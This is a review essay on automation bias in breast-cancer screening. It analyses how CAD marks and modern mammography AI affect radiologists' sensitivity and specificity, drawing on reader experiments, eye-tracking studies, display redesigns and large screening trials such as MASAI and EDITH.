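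False marks may do harm through distraction alone. In *Detecting abnormalities in noncued areas of digitized mammograms* (Poller, Zheng and colleagues, 2002), one radiologist disregarded every marked area and reported only what he found elsewhere. He detected between 43% and 60% of the unmarked abnormalities, compared with 76% when the display had no marks. That comparison is slightly unfair, because the abnormalities that software fails to mark may be harder to see. But he also found fewer when false marks rose from 0.5 to 2 per image, which is a cleaner comparison. Treating the absence of a mark as a sign of health doesn't explain this drop well. When software marks more harmless areas, an unmarked area is weaker evidence of health, so a reader who weighed the evidence correctly would rely on it less. The study tested only one radiologist, so its result is only suggestive.

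### Stronger readers and harder cancers

The averages may also hide differences between readers. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed the trial's data to model how the effect of CAD varied with the difficulty of the cancer and the skill of the reader. They measured difficulty as the share of readers who missed the cancer without CAD, and skill as sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 1 for perfect discrimination and 0 for none.

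CAD raised the 44 weaker readers' sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8). It lowered the six strongest readers' sensitivity on the 15 harder cancers by 14.5 points (3.4 to 25.7).

The loss is large, but it amounts to about 13 decisions out of 90, and the researchers set the cutoff between strong and weak readers after seeing where the effect changed direction. Some of the loss may also be regression to the mean, because the six best scores reflect some good luck as well as skill, and the luck won't repeat in a second reading. Without CAD, the six recalled 40% of the hard cancers, against 29% for the other readers. Subtracting the 14.5-point loss leaves them at about 26%, close to the other readers' rate without CAD.

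Povyakalo and colleagues thought regression to the mean was unlikely to have had much effect on their results, because readers' scores were only weakly related to their sensitivity. The 2008 analysis gives them some support. It ranked readers on both sets of readings, which reduces the problem, and still found that the most effective 10 to 20% did worse with CAD on features of moderate difficulty. But the software had marked those features correctly, so missing marks can't be the reason. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that marks may distract good readers, or that readers who have dismissed many false marks may start to find a marginal spot less suspicious when it is marked.

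*Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system* suggests the opposite. Seven breast radiologists gained 3.2 points of sensitivity from CAD and 13 residents gained 2.6, though neither gain was statistically significant. The claim that CAD harms the best readers needs a test in which researchers choose the groups of readers in advance.

The finding about the software is firmer. The software marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only four of the 15 harder ones, so it was most likely to mark cancers that readers would have found anyway.

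### How many cancers the software has to mark

Sensitivity involves the same trade-off between gains and losses as average accuracy. If the software marks a share *m* of all cancers, and readers gain *g* on those and lose *h* on the rest, the net change is

*m* × *g* − (1 − *m*) × *h*,

which is zero when *m* = *h* / (*g* + *h*). The ImageChecker's label, which Povyakalo and colleagues quote, stated that "the potential for missed lesions is not increased" if readers used the device as directed. That would make *h* zero, and any gain at all would be a net gain.

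In Taplin's study, radiologists' sensitivity rose 0.4 points on cancers the software marked and fell 7.3 points on those it left unmarked. With those changes, software would have to mark about 95% of cancers (7.3 / 7.7) for the gain to offset the loss. When Morton and colleagues tested CAD in real screening at the Mayo Clinic, it marked 76%. If sensitivity there had changed as it did in Taplin's study, it would have fallen by about 1.4 points overall, and it would still have fallen slightly if the software had marked 90%.

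But the break-even share depends heavily on *g*, and the estimate of 0.4 points is close to zero. If the true gain were 2 points, the share would drop to 78%. In the British trial, readers gained 1.6 points on marked cancers and lost 2.3 on unmarked ones, which gives a break-even share of 59%. The software marked about three quarters of the trial's cancers, so sensitivity should have risen by roughly half a point, as it did. If the software had marked all eight of the extra cancers that the Mayo radiologists found, their gain on the 86 cancers it marked would be 9 points. Combined with Taplin's loss, that gain would lower the break-even share to 44%.

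Taplin's percentages aren't quite consistent either. If readers found 82.7% of marked cancers and 37.4% of unmarked ones, an average of 63.2% implies that the software marked about 57% of the cancers. At that share, the losses should have lowered overall sensitivity by about 3 points, but it fell by 1.2. The published figures may not all describe the same set of cancers. So 95% is a rough estimate from one experiment, too rough to show that software has to be nearly perfect before it helps.

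The formula also counts every cancer equally and leaves out false recalls. Software that marked the cancers readers tend to miss would have a larger *g* than software that marked the obvious ones, even if both marked the same number. For this reason, Alberdi and colleagues suggest in a 2005 paper that the software be tuned to readers' weaknesses, even if this doesn't make it more accurate overall.

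### What an unmarked mammogram implies

According to *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, a review of the technology, radiologists must not disregard a suspicious finding because CAD failed to mark it. A reader who follows this rule uses a mark as evidence but ignores the absence of one, even though if a mark makes cancer more likely, its absence makes cancer less likely.

Suppose that 60 women in 10,000 have cancer, and that the software puts at least one mark on 90% of their mammograms. The first column of figures below is for software that, like the early ImageChecker, leaves few normal mammograms unmarked. We set that share at 27%, which is within the range that Alberdi and colleagues report for the British trial. The second column is for more selective software that leaves 95% of normal mammograms unmarked.

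| Per 10,000 women | 27% of normal cases unmarked | 95% of normal cases unmarked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mammograms without marks | 2,690 | 9,449 |
| Cancers among them | 6 | 6 |
| Chance of cancer if unmarked | 0.22% | 0.06% |
| Mammograms with marks | 7,310 | 551 |
| Cancers among them | 54 | 54 |
| Chance of cancer if marked | 0.74% | 9.8% |

Before a reader sees the software's output, she knows only that the chance of cancer is 0.6%. With the older software, a mark raises that chance only to 0.74%, while the absence of marks cuts it by almost two thirds. The designers meant the marks to be informative, but their absence was more informative. This is consistent with a study cited in *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, in which radiologists rejected 97.4% of the marks.

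The 0.22% figure may even be too high, because developers usually count a cancer as marked only if the mark is in the right place. If the software misses 10% of cancers by that standard, most of those mammograms will still have a false mark somewhere, so fewer than 10% of mammograms with cancer will be blank. If false marks are as common on mammograms with missed cancers as on normal ones, the chance of cancer on a blank mammogram is about 0.06% with the older software too.

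Now that the software is more selective, about one marked mammogram in ten has a cancer, so the marks are worth looking at. The great majority of women have unmarked mammograms, and their risk is roughly one in 1,600. The software doesn't label these women cancer-free, but a reader who knows how it performs can infer that each of them probably is. This makes pointing hard to separate from concluding, and more so as the software improves, because an unmarked mammogram becomes stronger evidence that there is no cancer.

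In *Automation Bias in Medical Decision Making*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005) call relying on the absence of marks arguably a rational strategy rather than a bias, because unmarked cases are nearly always normal. In their longer paper of the same year, they argue that asking readers to give missing marks no weight may be psychologically impossible as well as "normatively incorrect".

Relying on missing marks has benefits. In the British trial, it was associated with a fall of more than a third in false recalls among unmarked normal cases. For every 10,000 women screened, the older software would leave 2,684 normal mammograms and six cancers unmarked. If readers normally recall about 3.5% of healthy women, as in England, the same proportional fall would spare about 35 women a needless recall. If readers also detected unmarked cancers 7.3 percentage points less often, as in Taplin's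 study, they would miss about 0.4 more cancers. That is about 80 false recalls avoided for each additional cancer missed. People will disagree about whether the tradeoff is worthwhile, but it isn't obviously foolish.

A weakness in the argument is that 90% is an average over easy and hard cancers. Readers don't need help with an obvious tumour. They are tempted to consult the marks when they see something faint and can't decide, and the software tends to miss those cancers too.

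Suppose a reader thinks a faint spot has a 10% chance of being cancer, and the software leaves 80% of harmless spots like it unmarked. If the software marked 90% of cancers that looked like this, a missing mark should lower her estimate to 1.4%, and she could reasonably decide not to call the woman back. If it marked only four in 15 of them, as it did with the hard cancers in the trial, her estimate should fall only to about 9%. A reader who applies the software's overall record to a doubtful spot makes a predictable error. She treats the software as an independent second opinion when it has trouble with the same images that she does.

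Alberdi and colleagues propose giving readers a procedure for weighing the absence of a mark roughly correctly. It would have to count for a lot on a clear image and very little on a doubtful one, so readers would need to know how often the software misses each kind of cancer, which they couldn't work out from a single sensitivity figure supplied by the manufacturer.

Even a reader who gave missing marks the right weight would do worse on some unmarked cancers than she would have done alone. Any weight she gives to a missing mark makes her less likely to recall women with these cancers, and she can't know in advance who they are. If preserving judgment means doing no worse than unaided whenever the software fails, she can do that only by ignoring missing marks, even though considering them usually improves her decisions.

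## Readers using current mammography AI

Current mammography AI marks far fewer healthy women than the ImageChecker did and, unlike the ImageChecker, usually attaches a suspicion score to each mark.

Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, ran Lunit INSIGHT MMG on the mammograms of 379 healthy women and counted scores of at least 40 out of 100 as suspicious. Only 15 of the women (4%) scored that high, whereas the ImageChecker marked most normal mammograms. Some products are much less selective. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the researchers set a program to match radiologists' sensitivity, and it placed 420 marks, 304 of them false, on the mammograms of 220 women.

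The score adds part of a verdict to each mark, and that verdict can be reassuring. Lunit's software displays marks with scores as low as 10, so a reader may see a "12" beside a mark. The mark draws her attention to the spot, but the low score suggests that the spot is probably harmless.

### Cancers that the AI missed

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested what readers do when this software is wrong. The full results appeared in *Radiology* in July 2026. Ten readers from the NHS screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with Lunit's marks and scores. An eye-tracker recorded their gaze in both rounds.

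The researchers chose the cases so that the AI would often fail. It had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and falsely marked 14 of the 20 normal mammograms.

On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. A typical reader found ten of these cancers alone but only five or six with the AI. This is over-reliance in the strict sense, and the drop is more than four times as large as the one in Taplin's study of the older software.

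Surprisingly, on the 14 normal cases that the AI falsely marked, readers recalled fewer women with the AI than without it, and median specificity rose from 21% to 39%. The marks' low scores may explain this. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one such case, in which two marks scored 35 and a third scored 10. Six of the ten readers picked out a harmless spot for recall when they read the case unaided, but only two did so with the AI.

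Taib and colleagues recommend that manufacturers focus on reducing missed cancers, since readers can dismiss false marks, but say the number of marks should not increase. For any given program these aims conflict, because lowering the threshold for a mark would catch more cancers but also put more marks on healthy women's mammograms, which was the problem with the older software. Reading would also take longer. Readers spent a median of 25 seconds on cases with no marks and 34 seconds on cases with four or more.

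### How far to trust the 32-point drop

The study is small, with 14 missed cancers, so each one accounts for seven percentage points of a reader's score. Every reader also worked unaided first and with the AI second, so the effect of the AI can't be separated from anything else that changed between the rounds. Remembering the cases is unlikely to have caused the drop, since it should have helped in the second round. But a reader who suspected she had recalled too many women in the first round might have recalled fewer in the second, even without the AI.

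*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the readers had little experience using AI. More experience might teach them where the software is weak, but it might also make things worse. Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna, whose editorial Hall quotes, warns that radiologists used to an AI performing well may not notice when a software update changes its performance. Clauser recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of local cases.

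Two thirds of the women in the test set had cancer, which is a less obvious problem. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues show how much the proportion of cancers can matter. They took 758 mammograms from Swedish screening, half of them from women who developed cancer within two years. Three radiologists read them in pairs, first without AI and six weeks later with it. Because the images came from real screening, the researchers also knew what the original readers had decided.

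| Who read the 758 mammograms | Sensitivity | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original readers, in routine screening | 61% | 98% |
| Study radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% |

Nobody had told the study radiologists how many of the women had cancer, but they apparently sensed that many did and became much more willing to recall women. The AI's threshold came from ordinary screening. When the radiologists could see its output, they moved partway back towards normal practice, missing 39 cancers they had caught before and catching 16 they had missed.

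Al-Bazzaz and colleagues distinguish two effects that people call automation bias. A reader may shift her threshold towards the AI's, so that she makes more false positives and fewer false negatives, or the reverse. Or she may copy the AI's mistakes, so that both kinds of error increase. The second effect is harmful, but the first may be an improvement, depending on her original threshold.

Taib's readers missed more cancers and made fewer false recalls. A shift in their threshold for recall may explain part of this, but probably not all of it. Going by the medians, the odds of a recall fell by about 74% on the cancers that the AI missed and by about 58% on the normal cases that it marked. Readers seem to have become more reluctant to recall in general and especially reluctant about the missed cancers, although 14 cases of each kind are too few to be sure of the difference. If the threshold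 did shift, part of the 32-point drop is a return from the unusual alertness that a test set full of cancers produces, and the drop would be smaller in a clinic.

### Searching less, or dismissing what they saw

The CAD experiments did not separate the effect of less careful search from that of readers dismissing spots they had already noticed. The eye-tracker offered a chance to do so. Taib and colleagues favour less careful search as the explanation, writing in a passage that Hall quotes that "reduced search effort and fewer pauses" led to undetected cancers.

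But the changes in gaze were tiny. With the AI, readers made 0.44 fixations (moments when the eye rests on one place) per second on the cancers that it missed, compared with 0.47 unaided. Over a 25-second reading, the difference is less than one fixation. On the falsely marked cases, the average fixation shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. A 6% fall in the rate of fixations does not easily explain a loss of almost half the cancers that readers had found unaided.

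The drop in fixations could still be the cause if the lost fixations would have landed on the cancer, and an average over the whole image can't rule this out. The measure is also coarse. Half a fixation per second, at about half a second each, covers only a quarter of the reading time, so it leaves out much of what the readers' eyes were doing. A better test would sort the missed cancers by whether the reader's eyes never reached them, passed over them briefly, or rested on them before she decided against a recall.

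Hall also quotes the researchers as saying that search changed only when the AI was wrong. This is odd because a reader looking at an unmarked mammogram can't tell whether the AI has missed a cancer or correctly found nothing. If people search less when there are no marks, they should do so in both situations. The study had only six correctly unmarked cases, which may have been too few to detect the change.

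In an earlier experiment, readers narrowed their search more and their accuracy improved. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025) reports how 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer. When the radiologists used the AI program Transpara, their gaze covered 9.5% of the breast area, down from 11.1%, and the time they spent looking at the lesions rose from 4.4 to 5.4 seconds. Their average AUC, the chance that a reader rates a random cancer case as more suspicious than a random normal one, rose from 0.93 to 0.97. Sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2%, just short of statistical significance, and specificity hardly changed.

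Looking at less of the breast is harmful only if the reader skips a part that contains a cancer. That can't have happened often in this experiment, because the AI was so accurate on these cases. Jeremy Wolfe of Harvard Medical School pointed out, in an editorial quoted in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, that the AI did better alone than the radiologists did with its help. The result is compatible with Taib's because it measures the effect of narrower search when the AI is nearly always right.

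Marks don't always narrow the search, either. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a pilot study of chest X-rays, radiologists looked at more of the lungs and spent longer on each image when boxes marked suspicious areas.

Al-Bazzaz's data fit dismissal somewhat better. In one reading position, 66 exams went from "flag" without AI to "don't flag" with it, and only two went the other way. In the second position, the counts were 102 and four. Random inconsistency would have produced more changes in the other direction. Nearly all the dropped exams were ones that the radiologists had originally placed in BI-RADS category 3, the mildest level of suspicion that they flagged, and they were less likely to drop exams with more signs of cancer. This would happen if they still noticed faint spots but dismissed them because of the AI's low score. But faint spots are also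 the easiest to overlook in a hurried search, and the average reading time fell from 21 to 13 seconds. Both mechanisms may have contributed, though the small changes in gaze in Taib's study make it hard to attribute the whole loss to search.

### When the AI suggests a category

Two experiments used outputs much closer to the concluding end of the range. In the study by Dratsch and colleagues, readers' accuracy fell steeply when the suggested BI-RADS category was wrong. That study used no real AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* explains that the researchers invented the suggestions, making the first ten correct to establish trust and then 12 of the next 40 wrong.

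The Milan study, led by Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology, used a real AI. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart, once unaided, once with the AI's suggested category, and once with the category plus a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI. In 30% of cases, the researchers secretly moved the suggestion by one category, making it wrong but believable.

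When the altered suggestion appeared before the radiologists had decided, they followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36%). When it appeared afterwards, they switched to it from a correct first answer in 61 of 180 (34%). These radiologists had already looked at the image and chosen the right category, so the second figure is good evidence that advice can change how readers interpret an image without changing how they search it.

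It also sits awkwardly with a popular remedy. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, tells trainees to form their own reading before they open the AI's output and calls this the cheapest protection against anchoring on someone else's answer. In the Milan experiment, reading first made almost no difference. (The two percentages count slightly different things, so a modest benefit could be hidden.)

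Heatmaps seemed to help much more. With them, the radiologists followed wrong advice in about 17% or 18% of readings, whichever order they used. This gives some support to the idea that pointing protects judgment, because the heatmap showed them where to look and let them check the category against the image. Two features of the design weaken this evidence. The heatmaps came in the last session, after the radiologists had practised with the AI. Also, if the heatmaps reflected the AI's original assessment, they may not have matched the altered category, which would have been a clue that something was wrong. A real AI mistake would not provide this clue, because the heatmap and the category would come from the same error.

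Dratsch has suggested another safeguard, showing the AI's confidence in each output, according to Imaging Technology News' *Effects of human-machine interaction must be carefully considered* (2023). The suspicion scores shown to Taib's readers were similar. But a score beside a mark can't alert readers to a cancer the AI didn't mark, and a low score for the whole breast would make readers more likely to trust the omission.

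These experiments don't show whether wrong categories do about as much damage as missing marks. Dratsch's most experienced readers were 37 points less accurate when the advice was wrong, and Taib's were 32 points less sensitive. But Dratsch's study had no unaided readings, so the 37-point difference is between two sets of images, whereas the 32-point difference is between two readings of the same images. The Milan figures are the share of readings in which radiologists followed bad advice, and choosing the wrong neighbouring category doesn't always change whether a woman is recalled. The AI's error rate was 30% in the two category experiments and 47% in Taib's, and people may trust an AI less once they have caught it making mistakes. Comparing a pointing output with a concluding one would require the same readers, images and errors, with only the type of output changed.

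### Readers who overrule the AI

Readers in real screening often give the AI too little weight, the reverse of what these experiments suggest. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial in Stockholm, Lunit's software acted as an independent third reader for about 55,000 women. DOTmed reports that when the software flagged an exam that both radiologists had passed as normal, the radiologists recalled the woman in only 4.6% of cases. They recalled her in 14.2% of cases when just one radiologist had flagged the exam, even though the AI identified cancer at a higher rate.

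*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found similar scepticism with a purer form of pointing, in which second readers saw a first reader's boxes but no scores. For half the cases, they didn't know whether a colleague or AI had drawn the boxes. They had roughly twice the odds of reaching the right answer after an AI error as after an equivalent human error, mainly because they rejected the AI's false marks. Telling them the source increased the share of errors they corrected from 13.6% to 19.1%.

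They were less good at finding cancers the first reader had missed. Across both kinds of first reader, they cleared 193 of 394 breasts that the first reader had wrongly flagged (49%) but found the cancer in only 20 of 52 that the first reader had wrongly passed (38%). Some difference is expected because missed cancers are harder to see than false marks, but the result still fits with Taib's. A reader can disagree with a specific mark, but when a cancer is unmarked, she has to find it herself and then trust her own suspicion.

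Doubting the AI does more harm as the AI improves. In a retrospective study of 115,973 NHS mammograms, the AI detected 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women and the first human reader detected 7.54, according to Imperial College London. Wolfe concluded from the Gommers experiment that the readers could have trusted the AI more.

### Whole screening programmes

Unlike these experiments, the Swedish MASAI trial measured whether AI improves screening overall. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. According to Lund University, the AI sent high-risk exams to two radiologists and the rest to one, and marked suspicious findings for them. About 90% of the exams in the AI group had a single reader.

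Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44% less reading, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. The final results cover interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after readers passed a mammogram as normal. These matter most here because they include cancers that both the AI and the radiologist missed. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without (ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial therefore didn't show that AI reduces interval cancers, but it ruled out a 20% increase, the limit the researchers had set in advance. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

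Programmes elsewhere have reported similar gains in non-randomised studies. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, detection in a German study of 463,094 women was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, and in Denmark it rose from 7.0 to 8.2 while false positives fell.

MASAI is far better evidence about patients than any reader experiment, and it should count for more in deciding whether to use AI in screening. But it doesn't show how well radiologists read the cancers that the AI missed, because a gain on marked cancers can hide a loss on the others. If an AI marked 90% of cancers and readers did 32 points worse on the remaining 10%, as in Taib's study, a gain of only about 3.6 points on the marked ones would offset the loss.

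An invented example shows why MASAI's totals can't settle the matter. Suppose each group of 10,000 women has 80 cancers that screening could find. The AI marks 68 of them in the group screened with AI, and would have marked 68 in the group screened without it.

| Cancers found per 10,000 women | Without AI | With AI, no over-reliance | With AI, over-reliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Of the 68 that the AI marks | 44 | 58 | 61 |
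| Of the 12 that it misses | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Total | 50 | 64 | 64 |

The totals match the detection rates in MASAI. In the last column, radiologists with AI find only half as many of the missed cancers as radiologists without it, but the total is the same as if they had found just as many.

Researchers could tell the two possibilities apart by running the AI on the control group's mammograms and comparing how many AI-missed cancers the radiologists in each group found. Randomisation should make these cancers about equally common in both groups. But any difference would have two sources, because most women in the AI group whose cancers the AI missed would have had one reader instead of two, and that reader would have seen the AI's reassuring output.

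A much larger British trial, EDITH, could separate these. The NHS has begun recruiting and will invite nearly 700,000 women, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). One of the trial's leaders is Fiona Gilbert, who also led the 2008 English trial of CAD. The registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), describes three groups. In the first, two people read each mammogram. In the second, one person reads it, then the AI acts as the second reader. In the third, the AI rates the mammogram first, then one or two people read it knowing the rating. In every group, disagreements about a recall go to further human readers.

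When the AI rates a mammogram as low-risk, one reader does the initial reading in both AI groups. The main difference is whether she already knows the rating. If readers who know it miss more of the cancers in these mammograms, the rating is probably making them less likely to recall women for further tests. A reader who expects the AI to check her work afterwards may also be less careful, so the comparison isn't perfect. The trial will measure reader behaviour as a secondary outcome, but enrolment runs until November 2028, and the final analysis of interval cancers needs about three more years of follow-up.

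## Experiments that changed how the marks are shown

The losses that Taplin and Taib measured could come from pointing itself or from how the software shows its marks. If a bright mark draws the reader's eyes away from a cancer elsewhere on the image, designers could delay the mark or replace it with a message beside the image. Neither change would help much if readers take a missing mark as a sign that there is no cancer.

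Radiologists have little time to test many displays, especially when cancers are as rare as they are in screening, because each reader would have to check thousands of normal images to see a few dozen cancers. Melina Kunar's group at the University of Warwick therefore built a task for people with no medical training. In *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) pasted a picture of a tumour onto real mammograms of healthy breasts and taught participants to recognise it. Participants pressed one key if they thought a mammogram contained the tumour and another if they didn't. On some images a red box represented the software's mark, and the researchers controlled how often the box was wrong.

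### Why people miss rare targets

In an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people looked for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

People miss more targets when targets are rare, partly because they stop searching sooner. Someone who glances at an image and answers "nothing there" will nearly always be right, and in eye-tracking studies, people often give up before they have looked at the target. They also want stronger evidence before they say a target is present. Some errors are slips from pressing the same key over and over, but letting people correct their last answer doesn't remove the effect.

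Kunar and colleagues found the same effect when they cut the share of mammograms with a tumour from 50% to 2%. They then showed the red boxes to another 24 people. When tumours were rare, this group missed about 25% of the tumours on images without a box, significantly more than the first group missed with no boxes at all. This is over-reliance in the strict sense, although the second group also had five times as many images to view in the rare condition and may have been more bored.

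Marks may also do more harm when targets are rare. In *Worse in real life* (Drew, Guthrie and Reback, 2020), people searched for a letter T among Ls, and ordinary marks did more harm when the Ts were rare. Most experiments with radiologists have used test sets with many cancers, so they could understate the harm in a clinic, where cancers are rare. The shift in threshold that Al-Bazzaz described would have the opposite effect, making such test sets exaggerate the harm.

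The evidence from medicine is mixed on whether readers miss more abnormalities when they are rare. One team slipped 50 mammograms with cancers into a screening service's ordinary work over six months, and the readers missed more of them than when cancers were common. Another team varied how often chest abnormalities appeared and found little effect on accuracy. In the later Warwick experiments, where participants were shown boxes and searched for a range of masses instead of one familiar tumour, rarity made no difference.

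### Searching before the marks appear

The approved American procedure is to read the mammogram first and look at the marks afterwards. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, tested whether this order helps. Participants saw 1,000 mammograms under each display, 100 of them with a tumour. Of those 100, 60 had a box on the tumour, 20 had a box somewhere else and 20 had no box. A quarter of the normal mammograms also had a box.

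In one experiment, participants either saw the boxes at once or gave an answer and then chose whether to see them. When given the choice, they asked for the boxes on only 34% of images, and were not significantly more likely to ask when a tumour was present. They missed 32% of tumours with boxes on request, compared with 26% when the boxes appeared at once, but their false alarms fell from 30% to 17%. Many participants were in a hurry, and Kunar discarded 14% of the data, largely answers given in under a fifth of a second.

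A second experiment removed the choice, so that the boxes always appeared after the first answer. Participants missed 21% of tumours, compared with 29% when the boxes appeared from the start, without making more false alarms. The improvement came mainly from images where the box was in the wrong place. On images with a tumour but no box, the order made no significant difference. When the box was correct, participants missed 11% of tumours if they answered before seeing it, compared with 6% if it appeared from the start, perhaps because they were reluctant to abandon an answer they had already given.

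Kunar suggests that a misplaced box made people suspect they had overlooked something, so they answered "present" without having found the tumour. That answer would have counted as correct, because participants didn't have to say where the tumour was. But the same reaction should have produced extra false alarms on normal images with a box, and it didn't. A simpler explanation is that people found the tumour on their first look, with no box to distract them, and didn't change their minds when the box appeared. If so, reading the image before seeing any marks would protect against a misplaced mark but do little about a missing one.

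The case for reading first seems to weaken as the software improves. Participants who read first did 5 percentage points worse on correctly boxed tumours. On the others they did better by an average of between 14.5 and 27.5 points, depending on whether the published averages count every tumour equally or every type of case equally. On these figures, reading first would stop being an advantage once the software correctly marked somewhere between 74% and 85% of cancers. This range is rough because it comes from 20 participants.

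Eye-tracking gives some support to the worry that people search less carefully when they expect marks later. Ethan Du-Crow and colleagues found that people who knew marks would follow covered less of the image on their first search than people who had no software. Kunar argues that the better results from reading first count against this worry, but they don't, because she compared reading first with showing the boxes at once, not with having no boxes. Someone could search less carefully than they would alone and still do better than someone distracted from the start.

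However, searching less of an image doesn't always lead to more misses. Fierce Healthcare's *Computer-aided detection could hinder image interpretation* describes two earlier experiments in which people shown marks searched a smaller area, but missed more unmarked targets in only one.

### Messages and warnings

A message beside the image can't draw attention to the wrong part of the breast. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) replaced the box with such a message and showed 300 mammograms, 30 of them with a tumour, to 152 people in four groups. The message correctly flagged 20 of the tumours and falsely flagged 90 of the 270 normal images.

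| Group | When the software suspected cancer | Otherwise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | "Cancer Present" | No message |
| 2 | "Cancer Likely" | No message |
| 3 | "Cancer Present" | "Cancer Absent" |
| 4 | "Cancer Likely" | "Cancer Not Likely" |

Overall, people still missed more tumours when the software failed to announce them, so an eye-catching box can't be the only cause. The gap was wider when every image carried a message, and wider with the word "present" than with "likely", although people who saw "present" missed the fewest tumours overall. False alarms were about the same in all four groups.

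An explicit "Cancer Absent" label therefore seems to do more harm than showing nothing, which gives some support to advocates of pointing. People may draw a conclusion when nothing is shown, but apparently a weaker one than from a written verdict.

Two problems limit what can be concluded from these results. In the second group, people missed more tumours with a correct "Cancer Likely" message than with no message, and Patterson and Kunar could not explain why. Also, nobody did the task without software for comparison. The researchers measure over-reliance as the gap in detection between announced and unannounced tumours, but the message could produce that gap by helping people find the announced tumours, without making them miss more of the others.

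The Warwick laboratory also tried warning people, in three experiments with 40 participants each. Half the participants read that the boxes were helpful and half read about their drawbacks. A mild warning that the boxes could cause people to miss a cancer if used incorrectly had no effect. In a stronger warning, participants read that the boxes were often wrong and that they should ignore them. When half the images had a tumour, the stronger warning reduced both false alarms and misses on images with a misplaced box, without increasing misses where the box was correct. When only one image in ten had a tumour, it reduced false alarms but not misses.

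Even the strong warning did not help people find tumours on images with no box. Skitka's explanation of the aid's errors had the same limit. A warning gives people a reason to doubt a box they can see, but it doesn't help them work out which of the many unmarked images needs a longer search. A hospital also seems unlikely to buy software and then tell its staff to ignore it.

### Findings that stay hidden until the reader asks

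Researchers in Nijmegen, in the Netherlands, changed the display more radically. They reasoned that readers often see a cancer and misjudge it, so help with interpretation might be more useful than help with search. Their workstation hides the software's findings until the reader clicks on a spot. If the software also considers that spot suspicious, an outline appears with a score and a colour between yellow and red; otherwise nothing appears. The reader can't display all the findings at once.

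Samulski and colleagues tested this with the ImageChecker in *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* (2010). Four screening radiologists and five other people trained to read mammograms each read 120 cases with and without the software. Forty of these cases had a cancer that screening had missed. The researchers measured how many cancers the readers located, averaged over thresholds that would recall 0% to 10% of healthy women.

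| Mean sensitivity | Without software | With findings on request | Scores combined by formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four radiologists | 24.9% | 29.3% | 32.7% |
| Five non-radiologists | 25.2% | 39.2% | 33.0% |
| All nine | 25.1% | 34.8% | 32.9% |

The overall gain was statistically significant, but most of it came from the non-radiologists. One of the four radiologists did worse with the software, falling from 30.2% to 25.7%. Reading took only about a second longer per case with the software. For the last column, the researchers averaged the scores of the readers' unaided findings with the software's scores. Radiologists did slightly worse using the software themselves than this averaging did, though with four people the difference means little.

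A larger experiment compared ordinary marks with findings shown only on request. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Using CAD 'on demand' may be more effective than prompts*, Rianne Hupse and colleagues had nine screening radiologists and three residents read 200 cases twice, once with each display. On a scale that combines finding cancers with avoiding false recalls, readers averaged 0.57 unaided, and ordinary marks did not improve this. With findings on request, they averaged 0.62, a statistically significant gain over reading unaided.

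This is the best evidence that the display matters for professionals, but the comparison has two weaknesses. First, only queried findings came with a score, so the benefit might have come from the score. Second, the unaided result came from the session with ordinary marks, before the readers switched them on. If readers searched less carefully because they knew the marks were coming, the baseline of 0.57 is too low.

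It is hard to tell from other work how much the scores contributed. Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008), in *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, studied eight British readers who read each mammogram before seeing the software's marks, which were larger on areas the software rated as more suspicious. When the software correctly marked a cancerous mass, readers recalled 94% of the women if the mark was large and 71% if it was small. The size may have persuaded them, but large marks also tend to fall on the most obvious masses, and readers might have recalled those women anyway.

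### A second opinion on one spot

When software displays its marks automatically, a reader who sees none can infer that it found nothing on the image. If the findings stay hidden until she clicks, every image starts out blank, so the absence of marks gives her no information and no reason to stop searching. This fits the results of Drew and colleagues' letter task, in which marks on request did not make people miss more unmarked targets.

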